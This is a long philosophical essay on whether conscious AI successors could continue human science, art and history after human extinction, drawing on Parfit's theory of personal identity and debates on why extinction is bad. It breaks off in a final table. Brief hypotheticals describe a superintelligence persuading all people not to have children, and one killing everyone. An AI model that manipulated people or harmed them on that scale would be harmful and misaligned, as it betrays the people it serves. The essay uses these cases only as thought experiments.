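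A defender of the human-only team could reply that Ramanujan had to be human to belong, and that this was too obvious to mention. But science has never been the work of all humanity. Knutzen discusses the objection that it has been limited to privileged classes in a few cultures, sometimes at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. He answers that interrupting a project can be bad even if not everyone shares it. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the connection between the team and the species. People who grew food for scientists or paid for their laboratories may count as participants, but humans who lived before science began, or never had any contact with it, took no part. It would be strange to include them in the team and exclude an AI that had done half of the physics.

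Nothing else in Knutzen's account requires that humans be the ones to continue these projects. He explains our projects by our capacity to learn from one another and build on what earlier generations knew, and a machine that learned from human writing would do the same. He does want the value of these projects to stay connected to ordinary human concerns, in contrast to philosophies of history in which people serve some cosmic purpose. An AI that answered our questions about gravity would probably meet this requirement, but one that dropped them for questions no human could understand might not, in which case it would have started a project of its own.

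If an AI can be on the team, human extinction need not leave science unfinished, provided such an AI is there to take up the work. An independent alien civilization can't finish it for us, however brilliant it is. The unfinished-business reading therefore falls between the neutral reading, on which either AIs or aliens could replace us, and a human-history reading, on which only human beings count.

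An AI working with human physicists could also complete physics while people are still alive. Humanity would then no longer need to survive in order to finish physics, and rapid progress in AI could complete many of our other unfinished projects within a few generations. Someone who finds that hard to accept may think that the goal was always for *people* to understand nature. In that case, human physicists would still have years of work to do to understand the AI's theory, as mathematicians would if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

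## Why a loss that no one suffers could be bad, and whether the answer requires humans

When an orchestra cancels a concert, ticket holders miss the music, but if humanity died out, nobody would be left to miss the symphonies never written or the physics never finished. Someone who thinks that every loss must be a loss *for* somebody can therefore agree with Parfit that the highest achievements lie ahead, and that no one but humans will make them, yet deny that losing them would be bad.

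Epicurus thought death could not harm us because we aren't around to experience it. The usual reply, as Toby Handfield explains in *A good exit*, is that death is bad for us because it deprives us of benefits we would otherwise have enjoyed, even if we aren't there to feel deprived. This reply is hard to extend to future achievements, because most of the people who would have made them will never exist, and it is odd to say that someone who never exists is deprived of anything.

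### Dying out and being extinct

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct involves suffering or cuts lives short. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because it prevents what would otherwise have come later. Pro-extinctionists such as Benatar think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although nearly all of them agree that killing everyone would be terrible.

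Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Nearly everyone can agree that it gets worse as more people die. When the last person dies, equivalence theorists think the badness levels off, further-loss theorists think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think things improve. In these terms, Parfit thought the jump was enormous.

A gentler example isolates the disagreement. Suppose a superintelligence uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. This is a version of Sidgwick's universal celibacy in which a machine does the persuading. Equivalence theorists would find nothing bad in it, but Parfit's second group would think it a disaster unless the machine or someone else continued the science and art.

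Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications, and still sees strong reasons to prevent extinction. Killing eight billion people would be unimaginably terrible, and the last survivors might suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because nobody could comfort them by saying that it isn't the end of the world. But these reasons concern the people who die. On an equivalence view, extinction involves no further loss that a successor's discoveries could make up for, and those discoveries wouldn't compensate the dead either.

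Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar position in 2017 by way of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle has to come from an individual on that individual's own behalf. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
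2. It would end rational life and civilization.
3. It would cause existing people pain or death.
4. It would traumatize people psychologically.

She concluded that contractualists can accept only the reasons about pain, death and trauma. People who are never born can't object to anything, and the end of civilization does not in itself injure any individual.

Her conclusion is about wrongness, whereas Parfit's is about badness. If an asteroid killed everyone, the event would be terrible even though nobody had acted wrongly. A contractualist can therefore agree that losing the highest achievements would be very bad and deny only that we owe it to anyone to prevent this. Contractualism also seems to give achievements a little weight. A physicist alive today might object, on her own behalf, to a policy that would make her life's work pointless, though her objection would weigh only as much as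 her own interest in the work.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to Finneron-Burns that merely possible people can have claims to exist. If they are right, extinction has victims. AI successors could not satisfy these people's claims, because someone who never lives gains nothing from what a machine achieves. But possible machines with good lives would presumably have the same sort of claim, so this is no reason to prefer human beings. The claim is also to a life rather than to achievements, and people could have wonderful lives without writing symphonies.

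### A last generation in every history

Humanity will not last forever, since the stars will eventually go out. Humanity can therefore only delay its extinction, and James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter when extinction happens.

As Handfield describes the argument, Lenman compares our dismay at imminent extinction to the feelings of people who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Many of our projects need later generations to carry them on, so the last generation suffers a real misfortune. But some generation has to be the last. Postponing extinction only passes the misfortune to other people, and from an impersonal standpoint it makes "no very obvious difference" which people suffer it.

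Handfield points out that postponing extinction would benefit the generation that would otherwise be the last, without making the new last generation worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. Each generation that faces the end therefore has a reason to put it off, and the reason is strongest for people close to the end. If everyone gave up philosophy soon after Handfield's death, for example, that would damage his own projects much more than Plato's.

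Lenman's argument is convincing about the misfortune of the last generation, which happens once in every history and so cancels out when we compare histories. But the highest achievements may differ between histories, since one that ends in a billion years may contain far better science than one that ends in 2100. Similarly, everybody dies once, but it still matters whether a person dies at twenty or at eighty, largely because of what they could do in between. So if achievements have impersonal value, which Lenman's argument does not disprove, the date of extinction matters impersonally.

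Lenman thinks people simply want successors who will think about them and their work, a wish he considers decent and ordinary, much like wanting children. A conscious AI that read our books and cared about what we had tried to do could satisfy much of this wish. Similarly, many couples who can't conceive adopt a child and love that child just as much, though some always regret not having a biological child. An AI that searched our papers for useful results and otherwise ignored us would console us much less, however great its discoveries.

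### Losses without losers

The most direct reply to the objection is that a loss can be bad without being bad for anyone. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which Torres discusses, Lionel Verney survives a plague that kills everyone else, and he mourns the science, poetry, sculpture, music and even laughter that will disappear with humanity. If a loss had to be bad for someone, this one would stop being bad when Verney died, but it seems strange that the death of the only mourner could improve things in this respect.

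Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, asks readers to suppose that humanity had ended in 1900. Everything good in the lives of people born since then would be missing, as would general relativity and nearly all jazz, and nobody would know. Most of us would call that a great loss, but we are hardly impartial, since we already love the music and owe our existence to the history that produced it.

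Another of Fanciullo's examples avoids this bias. In one future, people keep being born indefinitely, and all of them are miserable. In the other, humanity dies out peacefully. Nearly everyone would prefer extinction, even though nobody would be left to enjoy having escaped the misery. An outcome can therefore be better without being better for anyone who exists in it, which makes it harder to insist that an outcome is worse only if somebody in it is worse off.

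An objector can answer, in line with something close to Bennett's position, that the miserable people would exist to complain about their future, whereas no one could complain about extinction. But if only complaints count, one miserable life would make extinction better than a future with billions of wonderful lives, because extinction would produce no complaints. Very few people can believe that, so the impersonal reply seems stronger.

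If achievements have impersonal value, a successor's achievements would make up for the loss, provided that they were equally high and that someone was conscious of them. This also assumes the neutral reading, on which the value doesn't depend on the achiever being human. Someone could hold that only human science has impersonal value, but they would need a further reason.

### Attachments

Samuel Scheffler looks for the reason in the attachments of people who are already alive. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that humanity's survival matters to us more than we suppose, and in one respect more than our own survival does. He supports this with a doomsday scenario in which you live out your normal life but everyone else dies soon afterwards. He thinks many people would probably lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for instance, might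 see little point in work that could take another fifty years.

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, groups our reasons for wanting humanity to continue into reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. All of them begin with what we care about now. We love humanity, for example, and valuing singing or friendship partly means wanting it to last. On this view, extinction is a loss to people who now care about humanity's future, so no one needs to exist afterward to suffer it. Similarly, a parent who makes a will has a good reason to care what happens to her children after her death, even though she won't be there to see it.

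One objection is that this describes what people happen to care about, and someone who doesn't love humanity would have no such reason. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, partly answers this objection with a version of Scheffler's position. If we value something that really is *worth* valuing, we have a reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something just as good. This makes the reason more than a matter of taste, but it still applies only to people who have the attachment, since nobody has to care about every valuable thing.

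Scheffler's account only partly fits Parfit's argument. As Nebel explains, Scheffler thinks we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and acquainted only with things that exist. On this view, a music lover can't yet love a symphony that someone will write in the year 5000. Our attachments therefore give us strong reasons to want music and physics to go on, but much weaker reasons to want them to reach heights we can't imagine.

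Developing Scheffler's idea, R. Jay Wallace argues that when we love humanity, we love an "enriched" humanity, a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, rather than *Homo sapiens* as biologists define it. Wallace also thinks that biological limits shape nearly all meaningful human activities, including art, science and sport. If people changed those limits too dramatically, the resulting activities might seem to lose the value they have for people more like us.

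The argument that achievement depends on human limits is most persuasive for sport and some of the arts. A marathon would be pointless for runners who could cover the distance in a second, and love songs draw on ageing and the fear of loss. The argument is less persuasive for science, because a correct explanation of gravity is just as illuminating if the scientist found it easily. An AI successor would also have limits of its own, such as the speed of light and the difficulty of long proofs, and its struggles against them might produce art that meant a great deal to it.

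Even so, a successor's achievements would largely fail to make up for losing what we are attached to. Someone who loves a village and its festivals would not be consoled to hear that another village has better ones. But an AI that kept playing Bach and telling our jokes would preserve part of what Wallace describes, and perhaps more than a human community that had forgotten both. Attachments can also change. If the last human generation grew up among conscious machines and loved them, they might have as much reason to care about the machines' future as we have to care about our grandchildren's.

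### Humanity as something valuable in itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, and trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. As Fanciullo explains, Frick means the kind of value that natural wonders, cultures and great works of art have. Someone who claimed to value the Grand Canyon for its own sake but didn't care whether it survived would not understand what valuing it involves.

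Frick's argument for sustaining humanity doesn't assume that people are harmed by never existing, so someone can accept it even if they think adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Frick allows that we would no longer have this reason to sustain humanity if future lives were bad enough, and he wants humanity to flourish rather than merely last.

Frick's grounds for valuing humanity include its capacities for rational thought, for responding to moral reasons, and for making and appreciating art and science. A successor could have all of these. If final value belongs to *life with these capacities*, a successor would carry it on after human extinction, just as each new generation of humans does after the last one dies. Lavazza and Vilaça come close to this view when they ground humanity's intrinsic value in being sentient, conscious and rational. The philosopher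 Hans Jonas, whom Torres discusses, also comes close. He thought that humans give a moral universe its "foothold" in the physical one because they are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility. Successors who took moral responsibility would also provide such a foothold.

The value could instead belong to humanity itself, with the capacities explaining why humanity has it. A painting may be valuable because of its colours and composition, but a museum that burned the original would destroy something irreplaceable even if it kept a perfect copy. On this interpretation, a successor with the same capacities would also have final value, but humanity's value would still be lost.

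Wallace notes that Frick doesn't identify humanity in purely biological terms, since Frick also mentions our sense of history, cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Some of these details favour the view that the value belongs to humanity itself, because a history belongs to one particular group in a way that rationality does not. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns (2024) suggests that what counts as humanity depends on what we value about humans. If so, we have to settle what humanity is together with whether a successor preserves its value.

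### Debts to people who have died

Kaczmarek and Beard give a different answer to the question of who loses. They think that if we let humanity end, we wrong real people who are now dead. As Fanciullo reports their view, earlier people made grave sacrifices for later generations and for the long-term future of our species, and these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.

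We do seem to have obligations to the dead, such as keeping promises we made to them. It is less clear how long humanity must last for their sacrifices to have been worthwhile. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom got what he died for if his children and grandchildren have lived in freedom. It is hard to believe that his sacrifice would become pointless if humanity ended in the year 3000. Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, argues more generally that the significance of what we do does not depend on how long humanity lasts.

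Trisel's point is weaker against sacrifices for distant goals. Marie Curie died of an illness probably caused by her work with radiation. If she was working for knowledge, conscious successors who built on her results would help make her sacrifice worthwhile, and they might do so better than human descendants who had lost interest in physics. The soldier's case is different because a civilization of machines is not what he had in mind when he thought of his family's future. Most people who made sacrifices for "the future" never considered artificial successors, so there may be no fact about whether they would have been satisfied.

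Kaczmarek and Beard refer to the future of our species, which suggests that only humans could fully meet this obligation to our ancestors. But someone who gives up a comfortable life to end slavery is surely working for justice as well as for a species. The larger the share of our ancestors' hopes that were for knowledge or justice, the more a successor could do to fulfil those hopes.

The philosopher Günther Anders, whom Torres quotes, worried that human extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, because with nobody left to remember them it would be as if they had never existed. A conscious successor that studied human history could prevent this even if it never discovered anything new.

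### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He was thinking of buildings, institutions and works of art, but the idea also applies to humanity.

In the main argument that Nebel quotes, Cohen imagines someone who happily lets a sculptor destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty, to be thrown away once a better one is available. If the statue was valuable for its own sake, we should care about the statue itself, and not only about how much value there is in the world. We also value some things because of their special relation to us, such as a grandmother's ring. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, this bias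 toward keeping existing things is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify a replacement.

If Cohen is right, a successor's achievements would not make up for the loss of humanity, even if they equaled or somewhat surpassed ours. But his view covers only things that exist, so it doesn't imply that unwritten symphonies would be a loss. It gives us a reason not to replace humanity and its traditions, but no reason to hope that they will achieve more.

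Nebel thinks Cohen's argument has a gap, because we may care about a statue for its own sake and still wonder why this requires us to prefer it to an equally good replacement. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another may have nothing special to regret. We also have no reason to keep some valuable things, such as sandcastles, indefinitely. A conservative about humanity therefore has to explain why humanity is more like a statue than a sandcastle, and a natural explanation would be our capacity to go on learning for millions of years.

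Nebel's most awkward cases for Cohen's principle concern restoration. We would have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* if we could, but a bias towards existing things gives us none. The same difficulty would arise after human extinction. Suppose conscious successors could bring humans back from stored genetic material, but only by giving up part of their own civilization. Cohen's principle would favour keeping their civilization as it was, because it would still exist and humanity would not, which is a strange result for a view meant to take the loss of humanity seriously.

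Nebel prefers a conservatism based on concern for the good of valuable things that can fare well or badly. People are the clearest example, but it is debatable whether humanity as a whole can fare well or badly. If it can, the original objection has a simple answer, since extinction would be bad for humanity much as an early death is bad for a person. A successor's success would then not make extinction less bad for humanity, just as my neighbour's brilliant career would not make my death less bad for me.

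Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, can account for many of Cohen's examples without his bias. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that a thing's historical significance can be a source of its final value. An original manuscript would then be worth more than a perfect copy, and replacing it with one would lose value. This gives some support to the human-history reading, since a theory that completed a search begun in Babylon might be worth more than the same theory produced by beings with no past. But a successor that learned from us could inherit some of that significance.

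### Fanciullo's argument against additional value

Fanciullo argues that we should explain the badness of extinction by the welfare of future lives alone, and be suspicious of any additional value in humanity's existence. He is responding to Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard. He compares a future in which everybody's life is barely worth living with one in which everybody's life is barely not worth living. He expects most people to think the first better than extinction and the second worse. We can get from the first future to the second by changing one life at a time, so at some point extinction must stop being worse than the future we have reached.

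If only welfare counts, the turning point is exactly where the good and bad lives balance. If humanity's existence has an additional value, the turning point should come later, and Fanciullo asks where. Suppose each life has a welfare of +1 or −1, and the additional value is *V*. With *g* good lives and *b* bad ones, continuing is better than extinction when

*V* + *g* − *b* > 0.

If *V* is a million, extinction is at least as good as survival only once the bad lives outnumber the good ones by at least a million. Fanciullo objects that we have no principled way to choose a million rather than a thousand or a billion.

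A defender could say that humanity has its additional value only when total welfare is not negative. Fanciullo replies that the value then makes almost no difference, because it could make a future better than extinction only when good and bad lives were exactly equal. But this overlooks how good a future is, since a comparison with extinction shows only whether it is good or bad overall. With *V* at a million, a human future would still be a million units better than an equally happy future without humans, and that comparison matters when we ask whether successors could make up for the loss. The real problem with the proposal is that, at the point of balance, changing one life would wipe out the entire million, which is hard to believe.

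Fanciullo also considers whether some futures might be *imprecisely* equal to extinction. Neither Bach nor Einstein was clearly the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal, because one more good paper would not have made Einstein clearly greater. Similarly, a slightly unhappy human future might be neither better nor worse than extinction. A very unhappy one would be worse, and Fanciullo again asks where the change occurs.

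His question is fair, but anyone who believes in more than one kind of value has to face it, as Sidgwick complained. Adding up welfare requires uncertain weights too. We have to decide how many mild pleasures make up for an hour of agony, and at what point a life becomes worth living. Fanciullo avoids these decisions in his examples by making every life either barely good or barely bad. He admits that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, and that the facts about how much humanity is worth may be hidden from us.

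If correct, his conclusion would also count against the view of Parfit's second group, since the ideal goods are values in addition to welfare. A new theory of physics would then matter only as far as it improved someone's life. Successors could make up for the loss by having enough good lives, even if they never did any science.

### Comparing the replies

The replies that most clearly require humans rest on concern for things that already exist, such as humanity and its traditions, and give us little reason to care whether future achievements are the *highest*. The impersonal reply best supports Parfit's emphasis on the highest achievements, but it gives humans no special role unless we add a reason to care whose history the achievements belong to.

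| Reply | Who or what loses | Whether a successor's equal achievements would make good the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the process of dying out is bad (Torres) | The people who die | There is no further loss to make good |
| Possible people have claims to exist (Beard and Kaczmarek) | The people who would have lived | No, though possible successors may have similar claims |
| People want successors who remember them (Lenman) | The last generations | Partly, if the successor cares about them and their work |
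| Achievements have impersonal value | Nobody | Yes, on the neutral reading |
| We are attached to a human form of life (Scheffler, Wallace) | People alive now, who value it | Largely no |
| Humanity has final value (Frick) | Nobody need lose for the loss to be bad | Yes if the value belongs to any life with the right capacities, no if it belongs to humanity itself |
| We have obligations to past people (Kaczmarek and Beard) | People who made sacrifices for the future | It depends on what they were working for |
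| Existing valuable things deserve to be kept (Cohen) | Nobody need lose for the loss to be bad | No |
| Only welfare counts (Fanciullo) | Nobody need lose for the loss to be bad | Only if the successors' lives go well enough |

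## When a successor counts as part of human history

If it matters whose history an achievement belongs to, we have to say who can take part in that history. If only members of *Homo sapiens* can, human history ends when the last of them dies, and no machine can continue it. If other beings can join, some successors might prevent much of the loss from human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that we can count successors as preserving humanity's prospects only after defining continuity with humanity.

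### Definitions of humanity

On the simplest definition, humanity is all members of *Homo sapiens*, and it goes extinct when the last one dies. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers who write about extinction often mean something else. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", because he sees no reason why the boundaries of a species should match what we have reason to value. Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that people gave rise to. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres quotes, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, meaning roughly that their interests matter at least as much as ours. Such descendants could belong to another species or be non-biological.

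Torres points out that if a superintelligence killed everyone, humanity would still count as having survived under Bostrom's definition, because the machine would be intelligent and would come from Earth. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, humanity would have survived if the machine had enough moral status and counted as our descendant. Two people can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction even if one of them is trying to build our replacement. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by discussing "final" extinction, in which humanity disappears forever without successors.

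Bostrom's definition is much too broad for the human-history reading. It would count the clever reptiles that Darwin imagined as humanity, even if they evolved long after our extinction and never found a trace of us. Greaves and MacAskill exclude the reptiles by requiring descent from us, but their other requirement, moral status, has little to do with history. A machine that people built might deserve every protection we give one another and still take no interest in anything people had done.

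### Finneron-Burns's cases

Finneron-Burns uses three imaginary disasters to argue that humanity could end while human beings were still alive. In one, Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. The species has survived, at least for now, but people who worry about extinction would hardly be reassured by a few happy survivors.

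In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection spreads around the world and destroys people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. Finneron-Burns quotes Parfit on the ideal goods and infers that Parfit's second group should not think this outcome any better than extinction.

Ordinary extinction would end both the species and its achievements, whereas the virus would end only further achievement. The infected might live contentedly for a billion years, so a classical utilitarian could find a great deal of value in their future, but they would never prove another theorem. A believer in ideal goods could take consolation only in the chance that intelligence might evolve again. We could describe the disaster as the end of humanity, or say that humanity had survived but lost what made it most valuable. According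 to the achievements argument, the loss is equally great either way.

Hell on Earth is a future in which everyone's life is wretched, for example under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects most people would say that humanity had not survived in this case either. That view is harder to accept. Olivier Messiaen wrote his *Quartet for the End of Time* in a German prisoner-of-war camp, and a miserable civilization might still produce great music and mathematics, though not a just community. Also, if flourishing were part of what humanity is, humanity could go extinct during a long tyranny and come back when the tyranny ended.

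Finneron-Burns finally defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". The table compares her definition with the others.

| Has humanity survived? | Species | Bostrom | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Stupid Virus | Yes | Apparently not | Yes | No |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
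| Only AI successors are left | No | Yes | Yes, if they are descendants with comparable moral status | No |
| Only Darwin's clever reptiles are left | No | Yes | No | No |

Her definition excludes AI successors even if they can do everything that people can. She defends requiring human bodies with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species makes the discoveries, but it can matter *to us* that our own kind does. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

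Her argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Even if it matters to us that humans make the discoveries, it may also matter, perhaps somewhat less, that somebody makes them. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, adds that a feeling of kinship needs further justification before it can guide serious choices. People have often felt kinship only with their own tribe or nation, but we don't think the achievements of foreigners were worthless to them.

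### Generations that know nothing of one another

Finneron-Burns takes another case from Frick, which raises a problem for her own definition. Frick imagined people continuing as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that any earlier one had existed. He thought the species would survive, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity'" would be lost.

These people have human bodies and can reason. They might flourish, and each generation could develop songs and customs of its own. They seem to satisfy Finneron-Burns's definition, unless "culture" already means something that one generation passes to the next. But when she discusses the case, she suggests that they lack a connection to, and knowledge of, the people who came before and after them.

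Frick's generations would also achieve very little by our standards. Someone in the thousandth generation might be as gifted as Newton, but would spend her life rediscovering arithmetic. Even if one generation did something magnificent, it would not be continuing earlier generations' work, because it would have inherited only their biology. Biological descent is therefore not enough to make an achievement part of our history in the sense the human-history reading needs. A conscious machine that had studied Newton and wanted to correct him would have a better claim to be continuing that history.

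Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. A forest can also change gradually from oak to beech and still be the same forest. If humanity is like that, we need to know how much change it can survive and what kind.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

Parfit asked a similar question about individual people in the third part of *Reasons and Persons*. He distinguished two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, carrying out an intention formed then, or still having the same beliefs. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being eight, so she is only weakly connected to the child, but she is continuous with her because many links join each day of her life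 to the next. Parfit called the two relations together Relation R. *Can you be selfish without a self?* defines it as holding between two selves to the degree that they are connected and continuous.

Parfit argued that Relation R, not identity, is what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies. Both people who wake up remember his life and share his character and plans. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and a second success can hardly be as bad for him as death. But he can't be identical to both of them, because they are two different people. He would therefore have everything that makes survival worth wanting, without identity. In *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* (1976), Parfit explained that this is possible because Relation R can connect one person to several and comes in degrees, whereas identity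 is one-to-one and all-or-nothing. He defended the same view in *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007).

In an early essay, Parfit (1973) compared persons to nations to make this easier to believe. He observed that a nation's survival just involves certain continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities in England, so it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. But once we know exactly what changed after 1066, there is no deeper fact to learn about whether England ended.

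### Applying the theory to a civilization

Parfit argued from nations to persons. We can take his account of persons back to the collective case and ask how strongly a later civilization would be connected to ours. Four kinds of link seem important:

- Memory: its members know what people discovered and made, and that people did it.
- Aims: they pursue some of the same questions, artistic traditions and reforms.
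- Standards: they judge a proof, a piece of music or a law partly by standards they learned from us, or by later ones that they reached by criticizing ours.
- Causal descent: the similarities exist because of us, and are not a coincidence.

All four links are matters of degree, but the other three count only if there is causal descent, so we shouldn't simply average them all. A civilization that had independently developed mathematics exactly like ours would share many of our aims and standards, but it wouldn't be continuing our work.

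The difference between connectedness and continuity is especially important over long periods. If we assume, crudely, that each generation lasts 25 years and keeps 95% of the links it inherits, then after 100 generations, roughly the time since the Athenian tragedians, 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, would remain. Some links last much better, since students still learn Pythagoras's theorem. But over Parfit's billion years, nearly all direct connection to the present would disappear even if every generation were human. If strong connectedness were required, our remote descendants would fall outside our history. The human-history reading therefore has to rely on continuity, a chain of overlapping links that could pass through machines as well as people.

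Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, comes closest to making this move explicitly. He extends Parfit's graded connectedness to AI systems, and then to communities of humans and AIs. On his view, a community should judge a future by adding up everyone's wellbeing, with each individual weighted by how much of the community's "pattern" of laws, memories and relationships that individual carries. Several carriers of the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it. If the successors between them preserve a fraction *f* of the pattern, and each has wellbeing *w*, the sum at any moment is

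*f* × *w*,

however many of them there are. A trillion copies would add nothing to one.

Hendrycks thinks that a vast population of generic AIs would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships, which would make *f* tiny. He also gives little weight to the general knowledge that AIs acquire from their training text, because millions of models have it. That is a good reason to discount this knowledge when telling models apart, but knowledge of Latin and Bach would still strongly distinguish human civilization from an alien one.

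His formula also implies that an AI's share of the credit would jump if everyone else who knew Bach died, even though the AI had not changed. Hendrycks might accept this, since he thinks that shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would not be a cultural catastrophe, but shredding the last copy would be. But preserving *Hamlet* is different from writing plays, and his formula measures how well the carriers fare rather than what they achieve, so we need the other tests to assess their achievements.

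Other writers have extended Parfit's ideas. Sauchelli asks whether an AI could be "one of us", but treats "us" as a sum of individuals and sets aside the possibility that it is a more complex social object. Erler considers in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* whether particular people might be psychologically continuous with AI successors. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) offers mathematics that applies to institutions and biological lineages as well as AI systems, but deliberately proposes no criterion of succession.

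### Where the comparison is weak

A man facing Parfit's operation can wonder whether he will feel the pain afterwards. A civilization has no experiences of its own to look forward to or dread, so we can't infer that its continuity matters just because Relation R matters to a person. The comparison helps explain what would count as our history continuing, but a reason to care whether it continues has to come from something else, such as people's attachments or unfinished projects.

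Parfit's theory may also make continuity seem less important. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that the usual reason for thinking we could become posthuman assumes a person is just a pattern, while the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman assumes identity is something more. Similarly, if human history is just a set of links that come in degrees, we may wonder why it matters whether future science has those links, and return to the neutral reading. But hardly anyone thinks a nation or a language is more than such links, and people still care deeply whether their language survives. They can care about a history in the same way.

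Written records preserve the continuity of civilizations better than that of persons. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's example of a new doctor replacing an old one. The paper grants that clinical notes don't make the two doctors psychologically continuous. Yet the treatment can continue if the new doctor reads the notes and carries on. Science is more like the treatment than like either doctor, since it has always outlived the people who do it.

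Civilizations also divide and merge far more often than people do. Shkrob proves that if two descendants are structurally interchangeable, any rule based on structure alone must treat them alike, so a preference for one must rest on something else. This would be awkward if only one descendant could be an heir, but an intellectual tradition can have several. Greek mathematics had heirs in both Constantinople and Baghdad. Similarly, if two identical AIs took copies of our libraries to different stars, we would not need to choose one as the true heir of human physics.

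A more serious weakness is that people within a civilization have conflicting aims. In 1850 the United States had both slaveholders and abolitionists, and a successor that restored slavery would be continuing something Americans had done. Continuity with our history as a whole is therefore not enough for moral progress. Parfit hoped for a continued *advance* towards justice, so the successors would have to carry on the efforts of people who opposed injustice, including injustices most people at the time accepted.

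### Five possible successors

Genetically altered descendants are the easiest case if they grow up among people and learn what people know. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage turns our descendants into a new species, whose members still speak some of our languages, enjoy most of our art and improve on our technology. He suggests that we could count them partly because they are our "cultural successors". These descendants would have strong links of all four kinds. But genetic changes that removed curiosity or pleasure in music would weaken the links of aim, even if the descendants still looked human.

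An upload would be a human mind run on a computer that imitates the processes of the original brain. Bostrom stipulates that successful uploading would preserve memories, skills, values and consciousness. Whether the person would survive is controversial. A person could become a computer program on many psychological theories of personal identity, but not on animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism. Erler describes a "benign" kind of extinction in which humanity disappears as a species but its individual members live on in another form.

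We can decide whether uploads would continue human history without settling whether people survive being uploaded. Even if uploading killed each person and produced a perfect psychological replica, the replicas would know our science, share our aims and be able to finish our books. Human history already continues after the people who take part in it die. The deaths could still be a dreadful loss, but a different one from the end of human history. If the uploads were not conscious, their achievements would raise the same doubts about value as those of other unconscious successors.

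In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, inheriting its culture without its genes. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* cites Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as early defenders of the idea that it could be desirable for such machines to replace us. The comparison with children is useful because a child can carry on her family's traditions without being psychologically continuous with her parents, though she can also reject those traditions.

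How strongly mind children would continue our history depends largely on their upbringing. Hendrycks wants AIs to build shared memories and lasting relationships with people before they receive much autonomy. Machines that had spent a century doing research with human colleagues would have much stronger links to us than machines switched on after the last person died, even if both had read the same books. Machines that took up our questions and traditions would be much like the altered descendants, despite having no biological connection to us.

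An AI trained on human writing that pursues other aims has a much more uneven claim to be part of human history. An AI that aims only to make paperclips might know more of our history than any historian, and its knowledge would come directly from us. It could continue our physics if it understood the answers it found, but it would not continue our art or our efforts towards justice.

An alien civilization that had never heard of us would have no links of memory or descent to us, so its physics would not be part of human history even if it were identical to ours. Aliens who used our archives would have a better claim to be part of that history.

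| Successor | Memory of us | Shared aims | Shared standards | Causal descent | Continues human history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered descendants who learn our culture | Strong | Strong | Strong | Biological and cultural | Yes |
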